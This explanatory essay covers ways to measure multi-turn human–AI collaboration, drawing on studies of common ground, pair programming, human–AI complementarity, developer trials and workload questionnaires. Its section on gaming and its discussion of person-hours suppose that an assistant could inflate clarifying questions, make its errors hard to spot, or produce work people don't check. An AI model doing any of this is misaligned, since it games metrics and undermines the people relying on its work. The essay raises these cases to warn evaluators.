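# Measuring the Quality of Multi-Turn Human–AI Collaboration

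## What task success leaves out of a working session

People who work with an AI assistant seldom get what they want from one request. They ask for something, the assistant writes a draft or asks a question, they correct it or change course, and this repeats until they have a usable result or give up. Most tests of AI systems score only the final result, such as whether the code runs or the answer is right. A smaller body of research tries to score the process, using methods mostly borrowed from older studies of people working with each other or with machines.

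Suppose two employees of a housing association each need a four-page report on unpaid rent, and each asks an AI assistant to write it. The first sends a 40-word request. The assistant asks, in 30 words, who will read the report and whether "last year" means the calendar year or the financial year. The employee answers in 25 words and gets a 1,500-word report. A final 15-word request for a plainer summary gets a 70-word reply.

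The second employee sends the same 40 words and gets a 1,500-word report at once. It covers the wrong twelve months, which the employee explains in 45 words. The second version is written for tenants instead of the association's board, so the employee restates the goal in 90 words. The third version leaves one housing estate out of the total, and the employee takes 35 words to point this out. The fourth has the right figures but a muddled section on causes, so the employee rewrites that section by hand and sends it back in a 310-word message for the assistant to fit in. The assistant replies with a complete report each time, and the employee reads all of them.

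An examiner who sees only the two finished reports gives both 9 out of 10.

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Grade (pass mark 7) | 9, pass | 9, pass |
| Exchanges | 3 | 5 |
| Words the person wrote | 80 | 520 |
| Words the person read | 1,600 | 7,500 |
| Errors the person found | 0 | 2 |
| Times the person restated the goal | 0 | 1 |
| Sections the person rewrote | 0 | 1 |

Someone who reads 240 words a minute and types 40 would spend about 9 minutes on the first session and 44 on the second, not counting time spent thinking or looking things up. Both sessions count as a pass under pass/fail scoring, and a finer grade doesn't distinguish them either, because both score 9. If one assistant produced a hundred reports in sessions like the first and another produced a hundred in sessions like the second, both would have a success rate of 100%.

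*From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) reports real sessions that were rated equally but differed by a factor of about 70 in interaction cost. In *RealCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 91% of the successful interactive runs examined still failed at least one check on collaboration.

The neglect stems partly from how developers train assistants. The essay *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* points to the stage in which people rate a model's responses and training reinforces what they rated highly. Those raters judged each response in isolation. A clarifying question looks worse than a finished answer when raters can't see the later corrections it would have prevented.

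### Outcome measures and process measures

A *session* is one stretch of joint work between a person and an AI assistant, from the first request until they reach a final result or the person abandons the work. Its *trajectory* is the ordered record of all messages and actions, including the assistant's file edits and program runs. An *outcome measure* scores what the session produced, while a *process measure* scores how the partners worked. Researchers can compute a process measure by analyzing the trajectory, watching the session, or questioning the partners.

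Imai and colleagues write the division as two functions. A quality function, Q, takes the finished artifact and returns a number, and a cost function, C, takes the trajectory and returns a non-negative number. Q's input contains nothing about how the artifact was made, so distinguishing the two housing reports requires looking at the trajectory, however good the grading is.

The trajectory is also incomplete. If the second employee opened a spreadsheet to check the total, the chat record shows only the complaint that followed. *User effort* covers all the writing, reading, checking, correcting and thinking that a session demands of the person. Word counts capture writing and reading fairly well but barely capture thinking, so some process measures rely on an observer or a questionnaire.

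Besides cost, task success leaves out parts of the process, such as whether the assistant noticed its own mistake and whether the person knew what the assistant had assumed.

### Common ground and the effort of reaching it

Much of the trouble in the second session came from the phrase "last year." The employee meant April to March, the assistant used January to December, and neither had any sign of the mismatch until the report arrived. They lacked *common ground*, which is what partners know, and know that they both know, about the task.

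Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe how people build common ground. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of understanding, such as an "uh huh" or a fitting reply. In one recorded conversation, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara asks "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara then answers "no". On Clark and Brennan's account, when Alan first spoke the question, he had not yet succeeded in asking it. People stop checking once they believe the other has understood well enough for the purpose at hand, so a gossiping friend stops sooner than someone taking down a telephone number.

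The best-known experiment on this process is in *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986). Two students sat with an opaque screen between them, each with the same 12 cards showing abstract figures from the Chinese puzzle Tangram. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to describe them so that the other, the matcher, could arrange theirs the same way. Eight pairs did this six times, with the figures in a new order each time. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", and by the sixth round called it "the ice skater". Directors used 41 words per figure on average in the first round and 8 in the last, and their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Overall, the pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

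In the transcripts, directors offered descriptions they knew to be incomplete, ended them on a questioning tone, and let the matcher add to them or propose something better. This differs from older theories, in which a speaker, working alone, picks the shortest phrase that will identify the thing. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs therefore proposed the *principle of least collaborative effort*, which holds that people in conversation try to minimize their combined work, from when one starts to say something until both accept that it has been understood. More careful wording at the start generally means less repair later, but speakers still use imperfect phrases because time is short, the full description would be too complex to take in at once, or they don't know what the other person will accept. The last reason fits a first request to an AI assistant rather well.

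Clark and Brennan divided the work into eleven costs. The speaker bears the costs of formulating and producing a message, and the addressee bears those of receiving and understanding it. Both bear the other seven, including those of delay, changing speakers, making mistakes and repairing them. The size of each cost depends on the medium. Typing takes more effort than talking, for instance, and a well-timed "okay" is harder to give on a keyboard than on the telephone.

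A shortened version of the second session shows the three costs that matter most here. The employee types, "Please write up last year's unpaid rent." The formulation cost is the effort of deciding what to ask for and putting it into words. It was low here because the employee didn't specify which twelve months "last year" meant. The assistant answers, "Here is the report for January to December," followed by four pages. Reading them is the reception cost. Then the employee writes, "I meant the financial year, April to March," the assistant answers, "I have redone the figures," and the employee goes through the four pages again. These steps together make up the cost of *repair*, meaning any turn or action that corrects a misunderstanding or a mistake. The first employee wrote 25 words to answer a question and had nothing to repair.

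It is debatable whether people minimize their joint effort in conversation, as the collaborative principle predicts. In *Testing Dialogue Principles in Task-Oriented Dialogues*, Davies (2006) analyzed recordings of pairs in which one person described a route on a map and the other drew it. Davies coded the effort speakers put into the dialogue and compared it with the mistakes in the drawn routes. With practice, pairs made fewer mistakes and took fewer risks, such as naming a landmark without asking whether it was on the partner's map, but their total effort did not fall. Low effort was associated with poor routes, high effort showed no relation to success, and pairs did well when both partners put in similar amounts. Davies concluded that each speaker minimizes their own effort, sometimes to the pair's detriment.

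Davies's reinterpretation of an earlier experiment by Wilkes-Gibbs supports the same conclusion. Some participants had to learn a route well enough to direct a driver, others only well enough to estimate the driving time. Pairs with different goals later reproduced the route worse than pairs with the same goal, and the people with the stricter goal did particularly badly. Wilkes-Gibbs thought these people were adapting flexibly to their partners, whereas Davies thought their partners were unwilling to do more.

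Davies's evidence is limited because the coding scheme involves judgement and the missing link between high effort and success is a null result. But the paper's point about measurement is hard to dismiss. Clark's colleagues reported that joint effort went down based on counts of words and turns, when nobody had a concrete way to measure total effort. The principle may be more useful as two questions to ask about a session (how much work did it take, and who did it?) than as a law of how people behave.

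### Three older traditions

*All I Really Need to Know about Pair Programming* (Williams and Kessler, 2000) defines pair programming as two programmers sitting at one computer and collaborating continuously on the same design, algorithm, code or test. Researchers ran experiments on the practice because it looks expensive. *Strengthening the Case for Pair Programming* (Williams, Kessler and colleagues, 2000) reports that people who haven't tried it often reject it as a waste of resources. The paper describes an early trial with five programmers working alone and ten working in pairs. The pairs finished 40% faster and produced better code, but spent 60% more minutes when both members' time was counted. The two percentages don't quite fit together, since two people who each work 60% as long as a soloist spend only 20% more time in total. Either figure shows that a pair can finish sooner while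 putting in more total effort.

Research on team cognition developed around aircraft crews, military command teams and hospital teams, where each member has part of the information and nobody can do the job alone. Researchers first wanted to explain why competent people sometimes fail as a team. They looked for the cause in what members knew about the task and one another, and in how they shared information when something went wrong.

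Human-factors research studies people operating machines, especially in cockpits and control rooms. Designers needed to know how much attention a machine requires from its operator, and when operators rely on it too much or too little. As in human–AI collaboration, one partner was a machine, but it generally could not dispute what the task was.

### Rater agreement, construct validity and gaming

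Many process measures depend on someone's judgement, such as whether a message is a repair or a new request. If two people read the same trajectory and disagree, the count of repairs depends on who did the counting. Raw percentage agreement overstates how reliable the raters are, because some matches would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic, corrects for this.

Suppose two raters go through 100 user messages and mark the repairs. They both mark the same 20, and both pass over the same 65. The first rater alone marks 5 more, the second alone 10 more. They agree on 85 messages, so observed agreement is 0.85. The first rater marks 25% of messages and the second 30%. If each had marked at random at those rates, both would have marked 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5% of the messages and both would have passed over 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5%, which makes 60% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement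 beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most for rare events. If two raters each mark 3 messages in 100, and never the same one, they still agree on 94, but kappa is slightly below zero.

Imai and colleagues measured agreement on labels marking deliberate slowdowns in a conversation, such as a probing question. Kappa was 0.72 between two people and 0.64 between a person and the language model that labelled the full data. These are respectable figures, but they show only that the raters applied the labels alike, and all of them could still be wrong about what the labels mean.

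*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the thing it is named after. Word overlap is an unreliable measure of common ground because, although people who share common ground reuse each other's expressions, overlap can also come from repetition alone. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, reran the card-matching task with pictures of baskets, using human pairs, mixed pairs, and pairs in which GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, played both roles. Overlap in the all-AI pairs reflected repetition. They reused at least 60% of their descriptive words from one round to the next, but over four rounds their accuracy fell from about 92% to 77% and their long descriptions got no shorter. Only the human pairs became both more accurate and more efficient.

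A count of confirmations would have misled in the same way, because the AI matchers routinely confirmed whether or not they needed to. Task success is not a reliable sign of common ground either. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports AI agents that succeed in such games without forming conceptual pacts, the temporary agreements human partners reach on how to see and name a thing.

Questionnaires have the same weakness. Among sessions of similar quality, Imai and colleagues found that satisfaction fell as interaction cost rose (a correlation of −0.24 over 184 sessions). In their other dataset, of 42 sessions, users' confidence in the result rose with interaction cost (+0.41). A researcher could use either question to measure "the user's view of the collaboration", and the choice might reverse the conclusion.

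*Gaming* means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. It can happen without bad intent, because training that rewards a score favours any behaviour that raises it. The first housing session shows why a developer might reward an assistant for each clarifying question, but the assistant could then raise its score by asking three questions before every step. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* describes a trial in which users found a model repetitive and inefficient when it was instructed to ask such questions. An assistant can just as easily get a low count of user corrections if its errors are hard to spot. A measure that has been valid for every session recorded so far can therefore stop being valid once somebody optimizes for it.

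Anyone who applies a method from human teams to AI assistants should check whether it still measures the same thing when one partner is an AI, and whether its score could improve without the collaboration getting better. Least collaborative effort has problems on both counts. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs added up the work of two people, both of whom had to make an effort to talk. An assistant produces 1,500 words about as easily as 30, so its word count doesn't measure effort the way a person's does. Counting only the words the person types avoids that problem, but then the score also improves when the person gives up on correcting the report.

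## Comparing a pair with each partner working alone

In a pair-programming experiment, researchers give the same task to programmers working in pairs and to programmers working alone. They then compare the elapsed time, the total person-hours, and how much of the result was correct. The same design can show what an AI assistant adds to what a person would have done alone.

A pair can finish a task sooner than one person working alone but use more person-hours. Suppose a programmer at the housing association needs 10 hours to write a script that matches rent payments to tenants, and a pair needs 6 hours, or 12 person-hours. The pair would have to finish in 5 hours, half the programmer's time, to use the same number of person-hours.

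Accounting for correctness can change the result again. If 40% of solo scripts contain a fault that takes 8 person-hours to fix, and 10% of the pairs' scripts do, the expected total including repairs is 13.2 person-hours for someone working alone and 12.8 for the pair.

### What the experiments on human pairs found

Nosek's 1998 trial was the small early one described in the previous section, in which pairs finished 40% faster. The participants, all professionals, had 45 minutes to write a script that checked a database for consistency. In 2000, Williams and colleagues studied 41 students, who wrote four programs over six weeks, working in 14 pairs or alone. The pairs did better relative to the students working alone after the first program, which Williams and colleagues put down to "pair jelling", meaning that the partners had got used to each other. In Vanhanen and Lassenius's study of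 student teams working on 400-hour projects, pairing considerably raised the effort on the first tasks but made little difference later. A one-day trial may therefore overstate the extra effort that pairing takes.

The largest experiment lasted one day. Arisholm, Gallis and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating Pair Programming with Respect to System Complexity and Programmer Expertise*, hired 295 Java consultants from 29 companies in Norway, Sweden and the UK. They had 98 pairs and 99 individuals change a small program, which came in a simpler and a more complex design. The table compares the pairs' results with the individuals'.

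| | Elapsed time | Person-hours | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programmers | −8% | +84% | +7% |
| Juniors | +5% | +111% | +73% |
| Intermediates | −28% | +43% | +4% |
| Seniors | −9% | +83% | −8% |
| Simpler design | −20% | +60% | −16% |
| More complex design | +6% | +112% | +48% |

The overall figures hide how much the effect of pairing depended on the design's complexity and the partners' experience. On the simpler design, pairs were faster than individuals but less often right. On the complex one, they saved no time but were right much more often. Juniors gained most on the complex design, where pairing raised their correctness by 149%, from 34% alone to about 85%. Seniors working alone reached 81%, which left little room for improvement, and pairing did not raise their correctness.

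A stricter comparison sets two people working together against two people working separately. *Task Complexity And Effectiveness Of Pair Programming* reports an experiment in which researchers grouped students who had worked alone into "nominal pairs" after the fact, then compared the real pairs with the better and the worse member of each nominal pair. Arisholm's figures allow a rough version of this test. If a junior has a 34% chance of getting the complex task right, and two juniors succeed or fail independently, at least one of them gets it right 56% of the time. Real junior pairs did far better than that, so working together must have added something. On the simpler design, the same calculation gives 86% for two separate juniors, while real pairs succeeded about 83% of the time. Having two juniors work separately and keeping the better program would therefore have worked about as well,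 provided somebody could tell which program was better.

Lecture notes by Arisholm (2008) show that the 99 individuals came from an earlier experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, which weakens the comparison.

### What the pooled evidence is worth

*The effectiveness of pair programming* (Hannay, Dybå and colleagues, 2009) pooled 18 experiments, including every one above that reports a usable comparison of pairs with individuals. It expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A g of 0.5 means the average pair scored half a standard deviation above the average person working alone. Pairs did better on quality (0.33) and elapsed time (0.54) but worse on effort (−0.52).

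These estimates allow the true effect to differ between experiments, and it evidently did. The 95% interval for effort is wide, from −1.18 to 0.13, largely because of two experiments in which the teams of individuals also carried out formal code inspections. The inspections took time, so the pairs' effort looked smaller by comparison. Without those two experiments, the effort estimate is −0.85 and the interval excludes zero.

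The early trials are also influential for their size. Removing Nosek's 15-person trial changes the estimate for elapsed time more than removing any other experiment does, and removing Williams and colleagues' trial changes the estimate for quality the most.

Publication bias is another concern, because small trials with disappointing results may be less likely to be published than those with striking results. To check for this, Hannay and colleagues plotted each experiment's effect against its precision. Without bias, the small trials should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. If one side has too few, a method called trim and fill adds mirror images of the unmatched trials and recalculates the average. For quality, it added six trials, and g fell from 0.33 to 0.07. For elapsed time, it added two, and g fell to 0.35, with an interval that includes zero.

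Hannay and colleagues treat this correction as a test of how fragile the result is, since small trials may differ from large ones for other reasons, such as easier tasks. But the quality advantage nearly vanishes under a plausible correction, so it is weak support for pairing in general. They concluded that asking whether pairs are better isn't meaningful without saying who is in the pair and how hard the task is. I expect the same is true of human–AI pairs.

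### Drivers and navigators

In textbook accounts of pair programming, the *driver* types and thinks about the current line, while the *navigator* watches for mistakes and thinks about the overall approach. If pairs worked like this, a researcher could score a session by checking whether each partner did their job.

For *The Social Dynamics of Pair Programming*, Chong and Hurlbutt tested the idea by observing professional pairs at two start-ups for about 40 hours over four months in 2005. Apart from the typing, they found no consistent division of labour. In one session, Anthony was at the keyboard when he stopped to ask how the new method should decide whether to follow a link, a design question that the textbook assigns to the navigator. Partners of equal expertise raised such questions about equally often, but a partner who knew more about the task dominated. Control of the keyboard had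 less effect than task knowledge on who made decisions, and it could change quickly. One pair with two keyboards swapped control three times in two and a half minutes.

Pairs resembled a driver and a navigator when both partners already knew what the code should do, but they worked through the problem together when designing, debugging or reading unfamiliar code. Yet programmers commonly used the driving metaphor when asked to explain pair programming. In a questionnaire about roles, they could therefore have reported a division of labour that two observers couldn't see.

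### Complementarity and the weaker test

With an AI assistant, researchers can also run the second partner alone. That gives three scores for the same task: the person's, the AI's and the pair's. *Complementarity* means that the pair does better than either partner does alone. If L stands for loss, such as the share of cases a worker gets wrong, the condition is:

L(pair) < min(L(person), L(AI))

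Suppose an employee sorting 100 rent disputes gets 30 wrong, the AI gets 10 wrong, and the two together get 15 wrong. The pair makes half as many errors as the employee alone, so it passes the weaker test, L(pair) < L(person). It fails the test for complementarity because the AI alone made five fewer errors. The weaker test is the right one if the law requires an employee to decide each dispute, since the AI alone is then not an option. But it is misleading as evidence that the employee improves the AI's work.

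In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone applied both tests to 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the pairs clearly beat the person alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than the better of the two partners (g = −0.23). Pairs tended to outperform the better partner when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI. Most of the experiments involved decisions, often with the AI suggesting an answer that the person could accept or reject. Only about a tenth of the results came from tasks in which people created something. The AI systems in these experiments are now mostly outdated, but the pattern of gains and losses has a simple arithmetical cause that still applies.

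### A benchmark built to need both partners

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CentaurEval*, wrote programming tasks that neither partner should be able to do well alone. They used vague requirements, diagrams and poorly documented old code to make the tasks hard for the AI, and tedious work and a 60-minute limit to make them hard for the person. They accepted a task template only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of its trial versions and none of the other leading models tested solved more than 10%.

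Forty-five students and recent graduates, all regular users of coding agents, each did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot. They passed 18.9% of the tasks they did alone and 31.1% of those they did with the AI. The AI working alone passed 0.7%. On the hardest tasks, participants passed 6.7% alone and 23.3% with the AI, while the AI alone passed none.

This result satisfies the definition of complementarity, partly because of the admission rule. The rule ensured that the AI would score close to zero alone, so the person was nearly certain to be the better solo partner. The strict test, whether the pair beats the better partner alone, therefore became the weaker test of whether the pair beats the person alone. The result shows that these participants did better with an AI than without, but not how often ordinary programming tasks need both partners.

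The AI's solo score also depended on the set-up. It rose from 0.7% to 2.9% when a researcher stepped in to clear procedural failures without helping with the problem. The pairs used an average of 2.2 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task, against 0.5 million for the AI alone. Collaboration necessarily uses some of those extra tokens, but a fuller comparison would also have tested the solo AI with a similar token budget. The gap between 2.9% and 31.1% is probably too large for a larger budget to overturn the result, though it could with a stronger model and a smaller gap.

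The study used the models available in Copilot in July 2025. Luo and colleagues say that whether a task needs collaboration depends on the model, and that better agents may solve some of the tasks alone.

### METR's trials and the missing control group

In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran the weaker test with time as the outcome. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

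The slowdown finding is specific to the tools of early 2025 and to people working on code they knew intimately. The gap of roughly 40 percentage points between what developers believed and what was measured matters more for method, because it shows that developers surveyed about how much time they save can be wrong even about whether they save any.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the comparison was becoming unreliable. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them unaided. METR thought the trial probably understated AI's benefit, because developers may have held back the tasks on which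 it helps most. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it unclear how much time they spent on each task.

This problem will affect any measure that needs a score for the person alone. People who have worked with an AI for a year may be out of practice without one, or may refuse to work alone. Researchers can still collect solo scores from those who agree, but those scores no longer represent typical users.

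### An AI in the partner's seat

Some pair-programming studies replace a human partner with an AI or add an AI to the pair. *Will Your Next Pair Programming Partner Be Human?* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports on 39 students in a web development course who did six assignments under three conditions in autumn 2024. Median scores were 60 for human pairs with AI tools, 47 for human pairs without them, and 33 for students working alone with AI. Only the difference between 60 and 33 was statistically significant.

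That difference is between two people with AI and one person with AI, so it is mainly about the value of the second person. The students did none of these six assignments alone without AI, and the AI did none by itself, so neither test from the previous pages can be applied to the scores. Person-hours are also missing, even though one condition used at least twice as many people as the other.

In *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025) studied what partners learn from each other, which task scores don't capture. They recorded six human pairs and seven students working alone with an early version of Copilot, all on the same 45-minute task. In the recordings, they identified *episodes*, stretches of talk on one topic that begin when someone needs or offers knowledge. They noted whether each episode ended with the person understanding the point, accepting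 it on trust, giving up, losing sight of it, or deciding it didn't matter.

Human pairs averaged 35 episodes per session, and Copilot users averaged 18. As a share of episodes, Copilot users accepted something on trust more than twice as often as human pairs. They hardly ever lost track of a question, whereas human pairs did so in about an eighth of their episodes.

The episode count doesn't measure quite the same thing in both groups. The pairs talked to each other, while the Copilot users thought aloud on their own. That version of Copilot mostly offered code, so users couldn't easily ask it a quick question, and Welter and colleagues found that short questions and answers accounted for many of the pairs' extra episodes. An assistant that answers questions would probably raise the count without necessarily teaching the person more. How episodes end seems a better measure to reuse in other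 studies, although researchers have to infer understanding from remarks such as "I get it".

In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026), twenty students worked for 17 minutes in each of three conditions: alone with an AI, in a human pair sharing one AI, and in a human pair with an AI each. The AI mostly gave hints instead of full solutions. An estimated 23% of the final code came from the AI when students worked alone, compared with about 1% in each paired condition. Several students said they were more careful because their partner could see what they asked the AI. One pair, who talked little, still took 56% of their code from the AI.

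Daryanto and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of subtasks completed: 1.7 for a student alone with the AI, 1.5 for pairs sharing one, and 1.4 for pairs with one each. But a pair working for 17 minutes uses 34 person-minutes, so the pairs sharing an AI completed less than half as much per person-minute as the students working alone with it. Students rated the paired conditions higher for collaborative learning, which may well justify the extra time in a programming course. A company paying by the hour, however, would be misled by a summary that reported only "no significant difference in performance".

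### Do driver and navigator describe work with an agent?

A coding agent does the typing, so it is tempting to call it the driver and the person the navigator. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, didn't test these labels, but their survey gives a good idea of how well they fit. In August and September 2026 they asked developers who should do each of 19 activities, on a scale from 1 (the human alone) to 5 (the agent alone). These are some of the averages for the 171 respondents who used coding agents:

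| Activity | Average |
|---|---|
| Final judgement that a change is ready to ship | 1.71 |
| Deciding what a task must achieve | 1.88 |
| Developing and criticizing ideas in a plan | 2.57 |
| Judging which information matters for a task | 2.75 |
| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 3.01 |
| Splitting work into chunks a human can review | 3.21 |
| Implementing and checking with tests | 3.72 |
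| Mechanical clean-up | 4.01 |

The agent fits the role of driver fairly well, but the person doesn't fit the role of navigator. A navigator's main job is to look for problems in the driver's work, and respondents placed that task almost exactly midway between the person and the agent. They also shared the planning with the agent. From the writings of four early adopters, Ververs and colleagues had predicted that judging which information matters and splitting up the work would be human tasks, as they had been in 2025, but by 2026 both were shared. Similarly, 51% of participants in CentaurEval said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed. The survey respondents kept the authority to set the goal and accept the result, and they agreed almost unanimously that developers are accountable for an agent's mistakes.

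Respondents' preferences also depended on the task. When a task was unfamiliar and had subtle requirements, 78% of agent users leaned towards working on it together with the agent instead of dividing the labour, compared with 34% when the task was familiar and its result was easy to check. Chong and Hurlbutt saw a similar pattern in human pairs, who split into driver and navigator only when the next step was clear.

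The survey records what developers think the division of roles should be, not what they do, which is the weakness that Chong and Hurlbutt's work exposed. It also used a convenience sample, and 63% of the respondents who named a country worked in Germany. Still, it gives little reason to score human–AI sessions by how well the partners keep to two fixed roles, and an agent could score perfectly at "driving" by never questioning a bad plan.

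### How to tilt the comparison

A developer can make a pair look better by weakening the solo baselines. The AI working alone can be given an old model, a single attempt or none of the files that the person shares during a session. A tight time limit or a lot of tedious work lowers the person's solo score. Leaving out one baseline has a similar effect. For instance, the win rates reported for Collaborative Gym compare collaborative agents with an autonomous one, but not with a person working alone.

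CentaurEval uses tasks that the AI can't do alone, which guarantees the person a useful role. Researchers can just as easily do the opposite by choosing fully specified tasks with automatic tests, which leave the person little to contribute. A fair report would include how the researchers selected the tasks, how many they rejected, and the scores for the pair, the person alone and the AI alone, also on an unselected sample.

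Person-hours need a new definition for human–AI pairs. Researchers studying human pairs doubled the elapsed time because both partners were present throughout, but that makes no sense when one partner is software. If an agent runs for three hours and an employee spends 20 minutes instructing it and 40 minutes checking the result, the task takes at least three hours but uses only one hour of the employee's time. The price of running the agent must be counted as well. Reporting only the three hours would hide the time saved, and reporting only the 20 minutes would leave out the checking. An agent could also lower the measured human time by producing work that people don't bother to check.

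### When the AI alone gets better

Complementarity becomes harder to achieve as the AI improves, even if the person works as before. Suppose the employee who sorts rent disputes now reviews each of the AI's answers, corrects half of the wrong ones and mistakenly changes 3% of the right ones. If the AI gets 10 of 100 disputes wrong, the employee fixes 5 errors and introduces 2.7 on average, which leaves 7.7, fewer than the AI makes alone. If a better AI gets only 2 wrong, the employee fixes 1 and introduces 2.9, which leaves 3.9, almost twice as many as that AI makes alone.

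Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and s the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The person helps as long as c × e is greater than s × (1 − e), which means as long as

e > s / (c + s)

This employee's review does more harm than good once the AI's error rate falls below 0.03 / 0.53, or about 5.7%. An employee who spoils only 1% of the right answers would still help until the error rate fell to about 2%. This arithmetic explains the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' results. It also means that a falling complementarity score doesn't show that the collaboration has got worse. In the example, the pair's score fell even though its errors dropped from 7.7 to 3.9.

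A small gain is also hard to detect. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real effect), a comparison needs about 430 cases per condition to tell a 10% error rate from a 5% one, and about 2,300 to tell 2% from 1%. CentaurEval had 90 trials in each of its human conditions.

Developers could keep complementarity scores high by continually replacing the tasks that AI has learned to do alone. That is a reasonable way to keep the test current as AI improves, but scores from different years would then cover different tasks. It is more informative to keep some tasks fixed and publish the person's, the AI's and the pair's scores side by side, so that readers can see which scores changed.

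Even then, the comparison assumes that someone has already decided what counts as a correct result. If a person notices that the association is asking the wrong question about its rent disputes, none of the three scores will reflect it. Yet deciding what a task must achieve was among the things developers in 2026 were least willing to hand over to AI.

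## Measuring effort and who bears it

Person-hours count every minute of work equally. An employee who skims a correct report for ten minutes adds as much to the total as one who spends ten minutes searching for a missing housing estate. To measure effort more directly, researchers have asked people how hard they worked, timed the partners' actions, and counted what they wrote.

### Asking people how hard the work was

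The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. NASA researchers developed it in the 1980s for tasks such as flying an aircraft. After a task, the person gives six ratings from 0 to 100. Three cover the mental, physical and temporal (time pressure) demands of the task. The other three cover how the person coped, through ratings of their effort, frustration and performance. On the performance scale, a low number means they did well.

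NASA's manual adds a second step, because a factor can matter more in one task than in another. The person sees all 15 pairs of the six factors and picks the factor in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A factor's weight is the number of times the person picks it, from 0 to 5. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its factor's weight, divided by 15.

Suppose the employee in the second housing session fills in the questionnaire like this:

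| Factor | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Own performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Effort | 65 | 2 | 130 |
| Frustration | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Total | 315 | 15 | 980 |

The weighted score is 980 / 15, or about 65, while the plain average of the six ratings is 52.5. The difference comes mostly from frustration, which has both the highest rating and the highest weight.

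*Synthetic TLX* (Kuo, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 10% of the papers at the 2024 CHI conference, a leading venue for research on human–computer interaction, used the questionnaire. It also reports that researchers now commonly skip the weights, which take time to collect and have no clear benefit. But a plain average doesn't show where the workload came from. Another employee could rate mental demand and effort at 95, time pressure at 60 and frustration at 25, match the first employee on the other two ratings, and also average 52.5. That person worked hard on a hard question, with an assistant that caused little trouble. Judging the assistant therefore requires seeing the six ratings separately.

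Questionnaire scores do change with how an assistant behaves. In one of Kuo and colleagues' experiments, 54 people solved mysteries by asking a chatbot for files that contained clues. One version of the chatbot began every reply by restating the request, ended it by summarizing the file it had just shown, and kept inviting the user to take the next step. Participants reported a significantly higher workload with this version than with a plain one, although the extra text added no new information. *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026) similarly reports a markedly higher workload when people could edit only through written instructions than when they could also edit by hand.

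NASA-TLX still measures workload when one partner is an AI, because its questions are only about the person. But it covers only the workload the person noticed by the end of the session. An employee who accepts a report without reading it will accurately rate their workload as low. Another problem is that people rate their own performance better when the assistant's mistakes are hard to spot.

Kuo and colleagues also tested whether an AI could fill in the questionnaire on a person's behalf by having Gemini 3.1 Pro act as a human participant, do each task and then rate it. Its ratings for the mystery task correlated at 0.83 with the human averages, but it underestimated the workload in every condition of both text-based tasks. This method is therefore more suitable for comparing two designs before recruiting participants than for measuring how much effort a session took.

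### Weighing success against cost

A workload score doesn't show whether the work was worth it. Designers of telephone systems for train times faced this problem in the 1990s. One system asked a separate question to confirm what it had heard, such as whether the caller wanted to go from Trento to Milan. Another put its guess into the next question, asking when the caller wanted to leave Merano for Milan. The first succeeded more often, but its conversations were about twice as long, and nobody could tell which difference mattered more.

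Walker, Litman and colleagues (1997), in *PARADISE*, proposed using callers' satisfaction to settle such questions. Their formula is:

Performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ is the kappa statistic introduced earlier for agreement between raters, used in this case to compare the details exchanged in the conversation with the correct ones. Each c measures effort, such as the number of utterances or the number spent on repair. The function N turns each measure into a *z-score*, its distance from the average in standard deviations, so that measures on different scales can be combined. The weights α and w come from a regression, which finds the weights that best predict the satisfaction ratings.

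Walker and colleagues illustrated this with invented data on 16 callers. The system with separate confirmations averaged a kappa of 0.83 and 27 repair utterances, and its rival averaged 0.66 and 10. Total length dropped out of the formula because it rose and fell almost exactly with the number of repairs. The regression gave:

Performance = 0.40 × N(κ) − 0.78 × N(repairs)

The less successful system scored higher, 0.44 to −0.44, because repairs affected these imaginary callers' satisfaction about twice as much as success did. Even in the invented data, the difference between the systems wasn't statistically significant.

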